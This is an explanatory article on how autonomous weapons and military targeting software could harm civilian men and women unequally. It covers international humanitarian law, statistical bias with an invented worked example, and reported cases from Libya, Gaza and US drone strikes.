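# Gender Bias and Gendered Harm in Autonomous Weapons

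## What does it mean to call an autonomous weapon gender-biased?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Researchers, campaigners and some governments argue that such weapons could harm people unequally according to their gender. They fear that the software will treat civilian men as fighters because of their sex and age, that it will recognise women less reliably than men, and that the weapons will add to the gendered violence of war. The evidence for these fears comes mostly from drone strikes, software that recommends targets to people, and civilian artificial intelligence (AI), so its relevance depends heavily on how each term is defined.

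Governments discuss these weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that states use to ban or restrict weapons they judge excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's mandate is to draft elements of a possible instrument by consensus (CCW, 2025), so a single state can hold up a text. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the November 2026 talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty and that discussions will continue until 2028.

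Several organisations have brought gender into these talks. UNIDIR, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, is an autonomous, voluntarily funded institute within the UN that publishes research on gender and military AI. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation, publishes feminist work on autonomous weapons through its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will. The programme also reports on the GGE's meetings, including the March 2026 session (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition that campaigns for new law to keep the use of force under human control.

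### Autonomous weapons, decision support and drones

For years states had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and *What are LAWS?*, a reference page on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), still records none. On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a working characterization. The international lawyer Aurel Sari reports in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result, and without intervention by a human operating the system.

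The word "capable" is important here. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the closing session, the GGE's Chair explained that neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function determines whether it fits the characterization. The Chair also said that a weapon still fits if personnel give it a category of targets and leave it to find members of that category, a case that matters a great deal for gender bias. The Chair contrasted this with an attack on a particular formation that personnel have identified themselves.

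The software has to represent a category such as "enemy fighter" as a set of observable features. Someone must choose these features, such as a rifle, a uniform, a location or perhaps a male body of a certain age, or let the software derive them from data. Each feature is a proxy for whether someone is a fighter, which no sensor can detect directly.

Not every autonomous weapon sorts people. A missile-defence system that tracks incoming rockets, for example, does not have to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI. UNODA lists landmines among the older examples because an armed mine responds to a trigger without anyone directing it. The difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely operated one can be small. Some loitering munitions, which are drones with a built-in warhead that circle an area before they strike, rely on an operator on the ground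 to locate the target, while others use on-board sensors.

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to strike. For this reason, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats it separately from autonomous weapons, while counting both as military AI with humanitarian consequences. UNODA gives the simple example of a computer vision program that draws an operator's attention to objects in the field of view but cannot respond to them. A remotely piloted drone is different from both. A crew flies it from a distance, studies the video and decides whether to fire.

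People make the final choice with drones and decision-support systems, so these provide limited evidence about autonomous weapons. When a drone crew mistakes a young man for a fighter because of his age and whereabouts, the error is human. It is good evidence of that military's assumptions but weaker evidence about software, which may or may not inherit them. When a decision-support system makes the same error, the person reading the recommendation may catch it, or may let it through because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. With an autonomous weapon, no one has the chance to catch the error at that moment.

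The border may be less clear in practice. Sari describes networks in which one sensor captures the data, an analytical engine processes it and another component fires, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. He argues that the GGE's wording, read literally, could cover parts of such a network simply because they can contribute to an attack. A program built to advise human analysts might then become part of an autonomous weapon once someone connects its output to a launcher.

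### Whom the law allows an attacker to target

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties fight wars and protects people who are not fighting. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish civilians from lawful targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists these targets in its online casebook as combatants, fighters, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. Combatants are, broadly, the members of a state's armed forces other than medical staff and chaplains. "Fighters" is the usual word for members of armed groups in wars that are not between states. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose protection from attack only while they do so.

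Sex and age are not on this list. A thirty-year-old man who sells vegetables in a town controlled by an armed group is a civilian, as is his wife, even though most of the group's members are also men of about thirty. Military writers call people like him "military-age males", meaning men or older boys whom an observer judges old enough to fight, whether or not they do. The term has no legal force, and fitting it does not make anyone a lawful target.

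Under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies much of this law for wars between states, a person whose status is in doubt also counts as a civilian. An attacker who knows only that a distant figure is an adult man therefore knows too little to attack. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt, but software that produces a confidence score needs one. Somebody has to decide whether a score of 70 or 95 per cent is enough to release a weapon. That choice stays with people. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, restates the principle that IHL places obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines".

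Two further rules apply even when the target is lawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it turns out that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

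Wrongly assuming that men are fighters affects both who is targeted and how much civilian harm an attacker expects. Suppose that an armed group's commander is in a house with nine civilians: four men, two women and three children. If the attacker counts every adult man as a fighter, the expected civilian loss falls from nine to five, and an attack that should have looked excessive may look acceptable. The four men become targets, and leaving them out of the civilian count weakens the protection of everyone in the house. Verification suffers as well, because an attacker who believes that the men's status is settled has no reason to keep checking it.

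The ICRC complains in the introduction to its 2024 report on the challenges facing IHL that warring parties already deny civilians protection too easily on the ground that they are taking part in hostilities, and that some states treat "all feasible" precautions as a policy option. It therefore fears that algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules would kill civilians faster and on a larger scale.

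### What counts as bias

*Does Military AI Have Gender?*, Katherine Chandler's 2021 report for UNIDIR, defines gender as the roles, behaviour, activities and attributes that a society at a given time considers proper for women, men, girls, boys and non-binary people. It defines gender bias as the ways in which one gender is privileged over others. A camera can record height, gait, clothing or a face, but not social expectations about gender. Software may guess a person's sex from what the camera records, and the guess then carries any associations with being a man or a woman that the designers hold or the data contain.

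Blanchard and Bruun found that neither experts nor diplomats agree on a definition of "bias", and they sort the expert usage into a neutral account and a value-laden one. On the neutral account, bias is any skew in a system's performance towards some characteristic, environment or behaviour. For example, a self-driving car trained on data from London drives better in London. This skew wrongs nobody, and engineers sometimes skew a system on purpose to make it work well. On the value-laden account, bias is by definition a fault. The system treats some group of people unfairly, and the unfairness reflects inequality in society, where someone using the neutral account might see a stray technical error. People who want reliable machines tend to favour the neutral sense, while those who worry about discrimination favour the value-laden one.

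The same confusion has arisen at the GGE, where delegates have argued over whether bias can be wanted or intended. The distinction matters because the December 2025 draft asked states to prevent and mitigate "unintended bias". If somebody deliberately wrote a rule telling a weapon to treat every adult man in a certain zone as hostile, that bias would be intended, so it would fall outside this wording and be left to the general rules of IHL.

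Blanchard and Bruun noticed, however, that the states raising the subject are mostly concerned about unfair treatment by race, gender or class. They therefore define a military AI system as biased when a systemic skew in how well it works makes it behave in "unjustifiably different" ways according to people's race, gender, class or similar traits, which may prolong or deepen harm and discrimination. A workable definition of gender bias is then a systematic difference in how a system treats people that depends on their gender and cannot be justified. This covers weapons that run on hand-written rules as well as those that learned from data, although Blanchard and Bruun mainly have the latter in mind.

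The word "unjustifiably" is difficult to apply. In most countries women make up between 0.3 and 20 per cent of military personnel, according to a 2024 UNIDIR factsheet by Shimona Mohan and Dongyoun Cho, so software that marks more men than women as fighters may be right. A more revealing test is to compare how often it wrongly marks civilian men and civilian women. If a system assesses 1,000 civilians of each gender and wrongly marks 80 of the men and 10 of the women as fighters, its false-positive rate, the share of civilians it wrongly marks, is 8 per cent for men and 1 per cent for women.

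A developer might defend that gap with statistics that are sound as prediction but much weaker as a justification for killing. If most fighters are men, the same ambiguous object is more likely to be a weapon when a man is carrying it, so a system that ignored gender would make worse predictions overall. But IHL protects each civilian according to his or her own status and conduct, and the share of men in an armed group is evidence of neither. According to the ICRC's casebook, women must have the same protection as men and nobody may discriminate against them, and the law also gives them preferential treatment in some cases, including special protection against rape. A difference by gender is therefore not always wrong under IHL, but a lower standard of proof for attacking civilian men has no such legal basis.

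Chandler adds that correcting statistical bias in a data set would not be enough to remove gender bias. In statistics, bias means a systematic difference between a sample and the population it comes from. A data set could match the population exactly and still carry gender bias, because the population is itself unequal. For example, accurate records of a society in which men do nearly all the fighting would still link being male with being a fighter.

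### Claims that need separate evidence

Writers on the subject often combine several claims without distinguishing them. Mohan and Cho, for example, warn in one sentence that gender bias may lead to "misidentifying women as non-human objects or miscategorizing civilian men as combatants". A system could have either failure without the other.

The claim about civilian men concerns classification errors, in which the software correctly detects a person but assigns him to the wrong group. Chandler raises it to correct the habit of reading "gender" as "women". She writes that existing norms of war could make algorithms less likely to identify civilian men as non-combatants. If she is right, the result is a breach of the principle of distinction, and men suffer most of the direct harm. Testing the claim would require knowing the true status of the people a system assessed, which is hard to establish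 in a war.

The claim about women concerns recognition. Chandler reported in 2021 that voice recognition, image detection and machine translation recognised men at higher rates than women, and she expected military systems using the same methods to share this weakness. This claim is easier to test, since researchers can count how often a program finds the women in a set of images. The effect of the error on a battlefield is less clear. A weapon that fails to recognise a woman as a person might not select her as a target, but it might also leave her out of its estimate of who is near a target, or fire at her after classing her as an object. Adding pictures of women to the training data could reduce this error without changing how the weapon treats civilian men.

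The broadest claim is that autonomous weapons would worsen gendered violence, meaning violence that people suffer because of their gender or that affects them differently because of it. Chandler warns that military AI which ignores gender could limit human rights and undo progress made under Security Council resolution 1325, the UN's 2000 resolution on women, peace and security. Autonomous weapons could worsen gendered violence even if they misidentified no one. A force that persecutes people because of their gender could still use a weapon with identical error rates for men and women, and the weapon's effects would still fall on a society where women and men have unequal money, safety and freedom to move. Testing the software cannot show whether the claim is true, because that depends on who uses the weapons, against whom, and in what kind of war.

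## How could such weapons harm men and women differently?

An autonomous weapon could treat men and women differently because of choices people made years before an attack. A classifier is the part of the software that sorts people into groups such as fighters and civilians. To build one, developers usually collect records of past cases, label each one, and decide which features the software may use. The software then finds which combinations of features go with each label. The developers test it on cases they held back, and a military then uses it. Chandler argues that bias can enter at every step. The process is also circular, because the military's use of the software changes the data that developers collect next.

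### From past data to a rule

Chandler gives the example of the war in Afghanistan, where the decision to treat someone as an acceptable target depended partly on gender and age. Records of that war would therefore tend to show men of military age as potential targets and women and children as non-combatants. Software trained on those records would reproduce the pattern, so it would treat civilian men of military age as potential targets too. The data, she writes, "would fix a contingent determination as a rule". A soldier who judged a man hostile was deciding about one person in one place, and a colleague might have talked him out of it, whereas the software would apply the same judgement to every man with similar features. Chandler is describing what would happen if developers used such records, and she does not claim that anyone has built this weapon.

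Much of the problem comes from the labels in the training data. A photograph of a man in a street does not show whether he belongs to an armed group, so someone, perhaps an intelligence analyst or a drone crew, has to judge. If those people assumed that young men living near fighters were also fighters, the software learns to reproduce that assumption, and the developers count the matching predictions as correct. Just Security's *Embedding Gender in International Humanitarian Law*, an article on AI and targeting, explains that such historical patterns are harder to find and correct than one programmer's prejudice. They help an algorithm predict the labels, so nothing in the training process marks them as errors.

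Testing may not expose the problem either, since the same people usually label the test cases that developers hold back. A test can also be too easy. Chandler cites a 2019 comparison in which image-recognition accuracy fell from 97 per cent on one collection of photographs to between 50 and 55 per cent on another, where objects lay on their sides or in cluttered rooms. Moving a classifier from one war to another changes the people as well as the background. Clothes and head coverings that were associated with fighters in Afghanistan may not indicate a fighter elsewhere.

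### Why deleting "sex" does not help

Leaving sex out of the inputs does little to prevent bias if other features carry the same information. Suppose software observes 500 men and 500 women in a town where 95 per cent of the women and 2 per cent of the men wear a certain head covering. A program that guessed "woman" whenever it detected the covering, and "man" otherwise, would be right about 965 of the 1,000 people. Software trained to predict who is a fighter doesn't need to guess anyone's sex explicitly. If the training labels link men with fighting, it can learn that people without the covering are more often fighters.

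Build, gait and carried objects can work in the same way. Chandler warns that even apparently neutral features, such as uniforms or signs of a weapon, could bring in gender norms. In March 2026, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance (DCAF) brought together 36 people in Geneva, including military lawyers, diplomats and technologists. *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026), DCAF's summary of the meeting, says experts worried that a system might class young men with guns as lawful targets where men carry guns for hunting or ceremonies. A rifle is much better evidence than a beard, but its value as evidence depends on who normally carries one.

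Developers could remove these features as well, but they would soon have little left to recognise a fighter by. Deleting sex from the records also makes the bias harder to find, because nobody can compare false-positive rates for men and women without knowing each person's sex. Just Security therefore argues for data that developers can break down by gender. *Embodying algorithmic war*, a feminist study of drone warfare, reaches a related conclusion from theory, treating gender as evidence against the hope that algorithms can take identity and prejudice out of security work.

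### A worked example

In an invented example, a system assesses 500 men, 50 of them fighters, and 500 women, 2 of them fighters. It marks 90 per cent of the male fighters and 10 per cent of the civilian men, but 50 per cent of the female fighters and 1 per cent of the civilian women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 50 | 2 |
| Civilians | 450 | 498 |
| Fighters marked | 45 | 1 |
| Civilians wrongly marked | 45 | about 5 |
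| False-positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that a marked person is a fighter | 50% | about 17% |

A civilian man is ten times as likely as a civilian woman to be marked by mistake, so the system is biased against men when judged by its false-positive rate. But its precision, the share of marked people who are fighters, is lower for women. Half of the marked men are fighters, compared with about one in six of the marked women, so a mark against a woman is more likely to be wrong.

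Both calculations are correct. They give different results because fighters make up 10 per cent of the men but only 0.4 per cent of the women. If the system marked 90 per cent of fighters and 1 per cent of civilians in both groups, about 91 per cent of the marked men would be fighters, but only 27 per cent of the marked women would be. A system that wrongly marks any civilians cannot have the same detection rate, false-positive rate and precision for two groups with different shares of fighters, so somebody has to choose which inequality to accept.

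Chandler describes a civilian dispute over a similar choice. A 2016 study of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, found that it was twice as likely to classify Black people in the United States as high-risk. The program also overstated women's risk. Its developer replied that the method was statistically accurate and that the differences reflected inequality in society. Later research found that the program relied on proxies whose meaning varied with a person's race or gender.

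For a weapon, the false-positive rate is the better guide to the danger a civilian faces, while precision measures how much doubt remains about whether a person the software has marked is a fighter. The invented system does badly on both. A 50 per cent chance that a man is a fighter leaves much doubt, and when there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the law presumes that they are.

Now suppose that the weapon kills everyone it marks and that the military records every dead man as a fighter, as the United States reportedly did after drone strikes. The military would record 90 male fighters killed. Because the 45 men marked in error would be counted as fighters, the measured false-positive rate for men would fall from 10 per cent to zero. The five women would still count as errors, so a reviewer would conclude that the system endangers only women. Developers who retrained the software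 on these records would also start from at least 90 fighters among the 500 men, or 18 per cent, when the true share was 10 per cent.

*Sex and Drone Strikes* (Acheson, Moyes and Nash, 2014), a report for WILPF and the disarmament organisation Article 36, calls this a "self-reinforcing loop", in which the same assumption guides both the attack and the later assessment. The report is about people who choose targets from patterns of behaviour. Just Security applies the idea to machine learning and expects each strike to add more biased data. The loop breaks if investigators establish who the dead were without relying on that assumption, but the experts at DCAF's meeting thought that militaries lack adequate systems for assessing civilian harm and updating the software with what they learn.

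### Missed women and disguised fighters

The table includes only people whom the software has detected. Most systems have to detect a person in an image before they can classify that person, so a woman whom the system misses is never classified. Developers could therefore report a very low false-positive rate for women even if their system failed to detect many of them. The DCAF experts treated the failure to detect civilians as a separate source of harm from classifying civilians as threats. Their example was a system that did not recognise a minority dialect spoken in the target area.

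The invented system also misses half of the female fighters but only a tenth of the male ones, because it was trained on few examples of women fighting and learned to associate women with civilian life. Chandler fears that a program might both target civilian men and overlook women soldiers. Acheson, Moyes and Nash cite research by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who noted that armed forces use sex to tell civilians from combatants even where women make up a high proportion of the combatants.

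An opponent who discovers the bias can exploit it. Small changes to an image can cause AI to misclassify it, and Chandler infers that soldiers might adopt camouflage that makes software class them as civilians, perhaps by changing how masculine or feminine they appear. The side using the weapon may then give less weight to signs that a person is a woman. Civilian women would lose whatever protection the bias had given them, with no benefit to civilian men.

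### How miscounting men distorts proportionality

Misclassifying a bystander can distort both sides of the proportionality judgement, the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage. As Acheson, Moyes and Nash observe, a man whom the attacker wrongly takes for a militant no longer counts against the strike, and may even count in its favour. In the earlier example of a commander in a house with nine civilians, counting the four men as fighters lowers the expected civilian harm and makes the attack appear to remove five enemies instead of one. Failing to detect the two women would lower the expected civilian harm further, so both errors make the attack easier to justify.

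With an autonomous weapon, commanders have to make much of this judgement before they activate it, when they may not know exactly where or whom it will strike. They must rely on general expectations about who will be nearby, which come partly from records of earlier attacks. If those records count dead civilian men as fighters, commanders will consistently underestimate civilian harm. The DCAF experts broadly agreed that software could help model a blast or estimate damage, but should not make the proportionality decision.

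Men and women can face different risks even if the attacker classifies everyone correctly, because weapons and daily routines expose them differently. A Just Security article cites a study of deaths in Syria between 2011 and 2016. Shelling and aerial bombardment caused 75 per cent of deaths among civilian women and 49 per cent among civilian men, while shooting caused 13 per cent and 23 per cent respectively. These figures support the claim that the choice of weapon affects the balance between men and women among the dead. They do not establish the article's conclusion that choosing bombardment will kill more civilian women than men. Aerial bombardment alone caused nearly 37 per cent of the women's deaths and 23 per cent of the men's, so it killed more men than women if more than about 1.6 civilian men died overall for every civilian woman.

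Just Security also objects to how attackers value lives. A commander may count avoiding casualties among the attacking troops, most of whom are men, as part of the military advantage, and may therefore accept more civilian deaths. An autonomous weapon that keeps those troops out of danger would give the commander less reason to accept those deaths, but it would not correct an estimate of civilian deaths that leaves out men.

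### Accidental bias and deliberate targeting

All the errors described so far can occur without anyone intending to harm men or women as such. WILPF's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) distinguishes bias that enters through data, labels and thresholds from a decision to program a weapon to target people by gender, race, disability or sexual orientation. Better data might even make such targeting more effective.

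Chandler describes an exercise in which military cadets programmed small robotic tanks armed with spears to attack balloons. Red balloons stood for enemy fighters and other colours for civilians, so classification was easy. Some cadets programmed their tanks to turn away from civilian balloons, while others were more aggressive and sometimes let their tanks spear civilian balloons freely. All the cadets had the same data, and the results depended on how each chose to program the tank.

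Some cases could also fall between accident and intent. A commander who knows that a system wrongly marks ten times as many civilian men as women, and uses it anyway, has not written a rule against men but can hardly call their deaths unforeseen. Speakers at DCAF's meeting said that negligence in finding or reducing bias could lead to violations of IHL. An investigator might struggle to tell accident, negligence and intent apart afterwards. A written instruction to attack every adult man is plain evidence of intent, but a system that has learned to select tall people without head coverings could cause many of the same deaths without any such instruction.

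### WILPF's account of gender-based violence

WILPF considers it gender-based violence to kill civilian men because their sex and age suggest that they are militants, although the term more often brings to mind violence against women. Acheson, Moyes and Nash accept that sex is not the motive for such attacks, but argue that the violence is still gender-based because the attacker uses sex as a proxy to choose targets. They also argue that, whatever the violence is called, a person has no control over his sex, so systematically using it as a criterion for targeting strips a section of society of its protection.

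One could object that "discrimination" describes this better, and that using one term for both a faulty inference and a campaign of rape hides the difference between them. It is also hard to say which deaths happened because of gender when a system combines many features. In the worked example, if the civilian men had the women's false-positive rate, the system would wrongly mark between four and five of them instead of 45. Gender would account for about 40 of the mistakes, but only if nothing else about the men, such as what they were carrying, explained the gap. Acheson, Moyes and Nash are not persuaded that conscription justifies the assumption about men. They regard a law that forces only men into the army as another instance of the same moral problem.

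The harm also extends to people who survive. WILPF argues that treating all men of military age as possible militants reinforces the idea that men are violent, which adds to the danger civilian men already face from forced recruitment, arbitrary detention and summary execution. Acheson, Moyes and Nash see a corresponding harm to women, who are easier to exclude from political authority if people think of them mainly as weak and in need of protection. Recording a dead man as a militant may also deny his family an effective remedy. How well the family copes then depends partly on its access to money and other resources, and an expert at DCAF's meeting pointed out that existing inequalities affect this access.

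WILPF places these harms within a larger theory. Acheson (2020), in *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems*, introduces two papers that treat the weapons as products of patriarchy and of "militarised masculinities", ideas of manhood tied to military force. On this view, autonomous weapons continue wider policies that devalue human life and put more distance between people and the violence they commit. A University of Southern Denmark page on Acheson's work describes the aims of patriarchy as domination, dehumanisation and marginalisation. The narrower claims about civilian men do not depend on this theory.

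One of the papers connects autonomous weapons with impunity, the failure to hold anyone responsible, which Acheson considers inherent in gendered violence. A survivor of an attack by soldiers may be able to identify a unit or a commander, but a survivor of an attack by an autonomous weapon might have to establish what the commander knew, how the developers trained the software and why it selected that target. DCAF's experts noted that when users cannot understand how a system works internally, it is difficult to determine whether bias was present or who is accountable for an error.

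### Would robots end wartime rape?

According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, several supporters of autonomous weapons made the humanitarian argument at a CCW meeting of experts that the weapons, unlike human soldiers, would never commit rape. The post connects this with a broader argument, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin made prominent, that such machines could behave better in war than people do. Homayounnejad and Overill report that a UN Special Rapporteur, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council, formally acknowledged the claim.

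Critics reply that the argument misunderstands why soldiers rape. *What's Wrong with the Idea that 'Robots don't Rape'?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), objects to the assumption that wartime rape is a spontaneous breach of discipline, since armed forces also use it strategically against civilians. Replacing soldiers with robots would not stop commanders from ordering sexual violence. WILPF therefore argues that someone could program an autonomous weapon to rape. PRIO adds that a soldier can refuse an illegal command but a robot cannot. That is too absolute, because Homayounnejad and Overill cite a demonstration in which a robot rejected human instructions under conditions its designers had programmed. But a force that wanted to use rape as a weapon could leave those conditions out.

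This reply depends on the future humanoid robots with dexterous hands that Homayounnejad and Overill have in mind, which are very different from loitering munitions or armed drones. The supporters' argument has a similar weakness. A weapon that strikes from the air does not replace the soldiers who search houses, guard prisoners and run checkpoints, so it would remove few of their opportunities to commit rape. WILPF's other argument, which also applies to existing weapons, is that war breaks up communities and raises the risk of sexual violence during and after the fighting, and that autonomous weapons will cause more wars by making force seem cheap and safe to the side that uses it. If WILPF is right, rape could become more common even if no machine ever commits it, but WILPF supports its prediction of more wars mainly by analogy with armed drones.

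## What evidence is there that this happens?

The most direct evidence would be a record of an autonomous weapon attacking people, including the sex and status of everyone it hit and everyone it passed over. Few autonomous weapons could have produced such a record. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study in the ICRC's casebook, reprints an August 2021 statement in which the ICRC said that militaries mostly used these weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods and in places without civilians. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles an area and dives at the radar of air-defence systems, so records of its use contain no evidence about gender bias.

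### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known possible exception is the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone from the Turkish state-owned company STM. It dives at its target and detonates an explosive charge close by. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. A panel of experts described its use in Libya's civil war in a report to the UN Security Council (2021). From late March 2020, the UN-backed government's forces drove Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. According to the panel, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

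Several news outlets took this to mean that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time, but the panel's wording doesn't establish that. The "or" leaves it unclear which weapon made which attack, and a drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one. James Vincent of The Verge, whose article Rešlová also reprints, pointed out that the panel never says outright that an unsupervised machine killed anyone. Vincent read "significant casualties" as referring to Haftar's troops, but in the panel's report the phrase follows a sentence about Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems and seems to describe losses of those systems. Long-range missiles and howitzers were also in use, which makes it even harder to attribute a death to the Kargu-2.

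Turkish officials deny the account. STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack until the drone carries it out, according to The EurAsian Times. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for issuing the final order. Demir was describing Turkish practice, and Libyan operators may have worked differently.

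Even a confirmed autonomous attack would reveal little about gender without details of the software. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* criticizes the panel for offering "scant technical detail". STM claims that the drone can distinguish targets by features as subtle as faces. UNIDIR thought it more likely that the drone could pick out moving objects and perhaps distinguish people from cars and buildings. Software that only detects people does not try to separate fighters from civilians, so it cannot mistake civilian men for fighters more often than civilian women, but it could still detect women less reliably.

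A more ambitious system would have to identify fighters by their features. In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu suggests uniforms and other visible signs of membership. He concedes that members of armed groups may wear civilian clothes, and that software might not distinguish them from farmers who carry rifles to defend their land. Whether such errors would fall mostly on men depends partly on the training data, which STM has not described in the material these writers quote. The panel's account of the attacks does not give the number or sex of the people hit. Neither UNIDIR nor Nasu cites an error rate for the drone, either overall or by sex.

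### Lavender and the check for men

The most detailed account of a gendered rule working alongside targeting software comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They described Lavender as a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in the rest of the population. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. The officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people at its peak.

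Lavender was a decision-support system, because officers still authorised each bombing. According to the sources, however, the only check they had to make on a suspected junior militant was that the target was male, and listening to the target's voice was enough. If Lavender marked a woman, the army assumed it was probably a mistake, because the military wings of the two groups had no women. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and doing dozens a day. "I had zero added value as a human," B. said, apart from being a stamp of approval.

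Such a check can catch a mistake only when the person wrongly marked is a woman. If software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women, the check removes the 20 women and leaves the 80 civilian men. About 8 per cent of the remaining targets are still mistakes. B. said that a militant would give his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. That man would pass the check because the voice on the phone was male, and the army would bomb him in his house with his family.

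About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, after which the army approved its general use. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have had no such affiliation. The figure measures precision, and +972 Magazine does not break it down by sex. It may also overstate the system's accuracy, since affiliation with Hamas is a looser test than being a lawful target. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers. B. said that on days without enough targets the army lowered the threshold, and the program then sometimes flagged police officers and civil defence staff. The 90 per cent rate may not have held at a lower threshold.

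Screening women out as targets did not keep them safe. The officers said that the army preferred to bomb suspected militants at home, usually at night, because their houses were easier to find. Two said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. One officer, A., said that if ten civilians were in a house they would usually be women and children, so "most of the people you killed were women and children". The policy therefore put civilian men at risk of being wrongly selected, and put women at risk mainly because they lived with a man who had been selected.

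The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. The IDF told +972 Magazine that such tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. The Washington Times (2024) quotes a further statement that the military "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". The IDF told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives and follows the rule of proportionality.

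Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. The officers are anonymous and their accounts are not fully consistent. The sources date the blanket approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war, while one of them, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. But testimony from six people with direct experience is better evidence than a general fear of bias, and the several who defended the system had no obvious reason to invent its faults. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) separately found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

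If the officers are right, the military using Lavender relied on maleness as its main safeguard against error, but this does not show that the program itself had learned to favour men as targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) explains that people first define the attributes of a Hamas member in a system of this kind, and suggests that a careless model might include "fighting aged" and "male" among them. This example is hypothetical, and the officers did not say whether sex was an input. The gendered step they described was a person listening to a voice. An army could easily give that step to software, and if it also let the software release the bomb, the result would be an autonomous weapon that applied the same rule.

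### American drone strikes

The evidence from American drone strikes concerns human assumptions, and software played little or no part. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the US government counted "all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. *Sex and Drone Strikes* recounts that a presidential aide called this a "wild oversimplification", but the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, observed that officials did not deny presuming that unknown men killed in a strike were militants. Another official partly confirmed the report, saying that if several men of fighting age were in a house where the United States knew people were building explosives or plotting an attack, it assumed that all of them were involved.

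A year later the White House issued a denial in a footnote to its new policy on the use of force, saying that males of military age may be non-combatants and that the government did not deem all such men near a target to be combatants. The footnote covered only operations outside "areas of active hostilities", and the government did not make clear which places those were. Nor did it make clear whether the statement applied to choosing targets or to counting the dead, which was what the newspaper had reported on. A government could count dead men as combatants without having targeted them for being men, although, as the previous section explained, such records would hide its mistakes from anyone who later trained software on them.

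Evidence about the choice of targets is thinner. In a "personality strike" the attacker has intelligence about an identified individual. In a "signature strike" the attacker acts on a pattern of behaviour that it associates with militants, often without knowing who the people are. Acheson, Moyes and Nash cite reports that most US strikes were signature strikes, which resemble the way an autonomous weapon would match people to a target profile. But the United States has not published its signatures. The 2013 footnote is at most a denial that being male was enough on its own to make someone a combatant, so sex could still have been one element among several.

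Casualty figures alone cannot show whether attackers treat men as enemies because they are men. By August 2014 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had identified 701 people killed by drones in Pakistan, of whom 579, about 83 per cent, were male. That share could be high because a careful attacker's enemies were nearly all men or because a careless attacker treated every man as an enemy. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need to know how many of the dead men were civilians and how many civilian men had been within reach of a strike.

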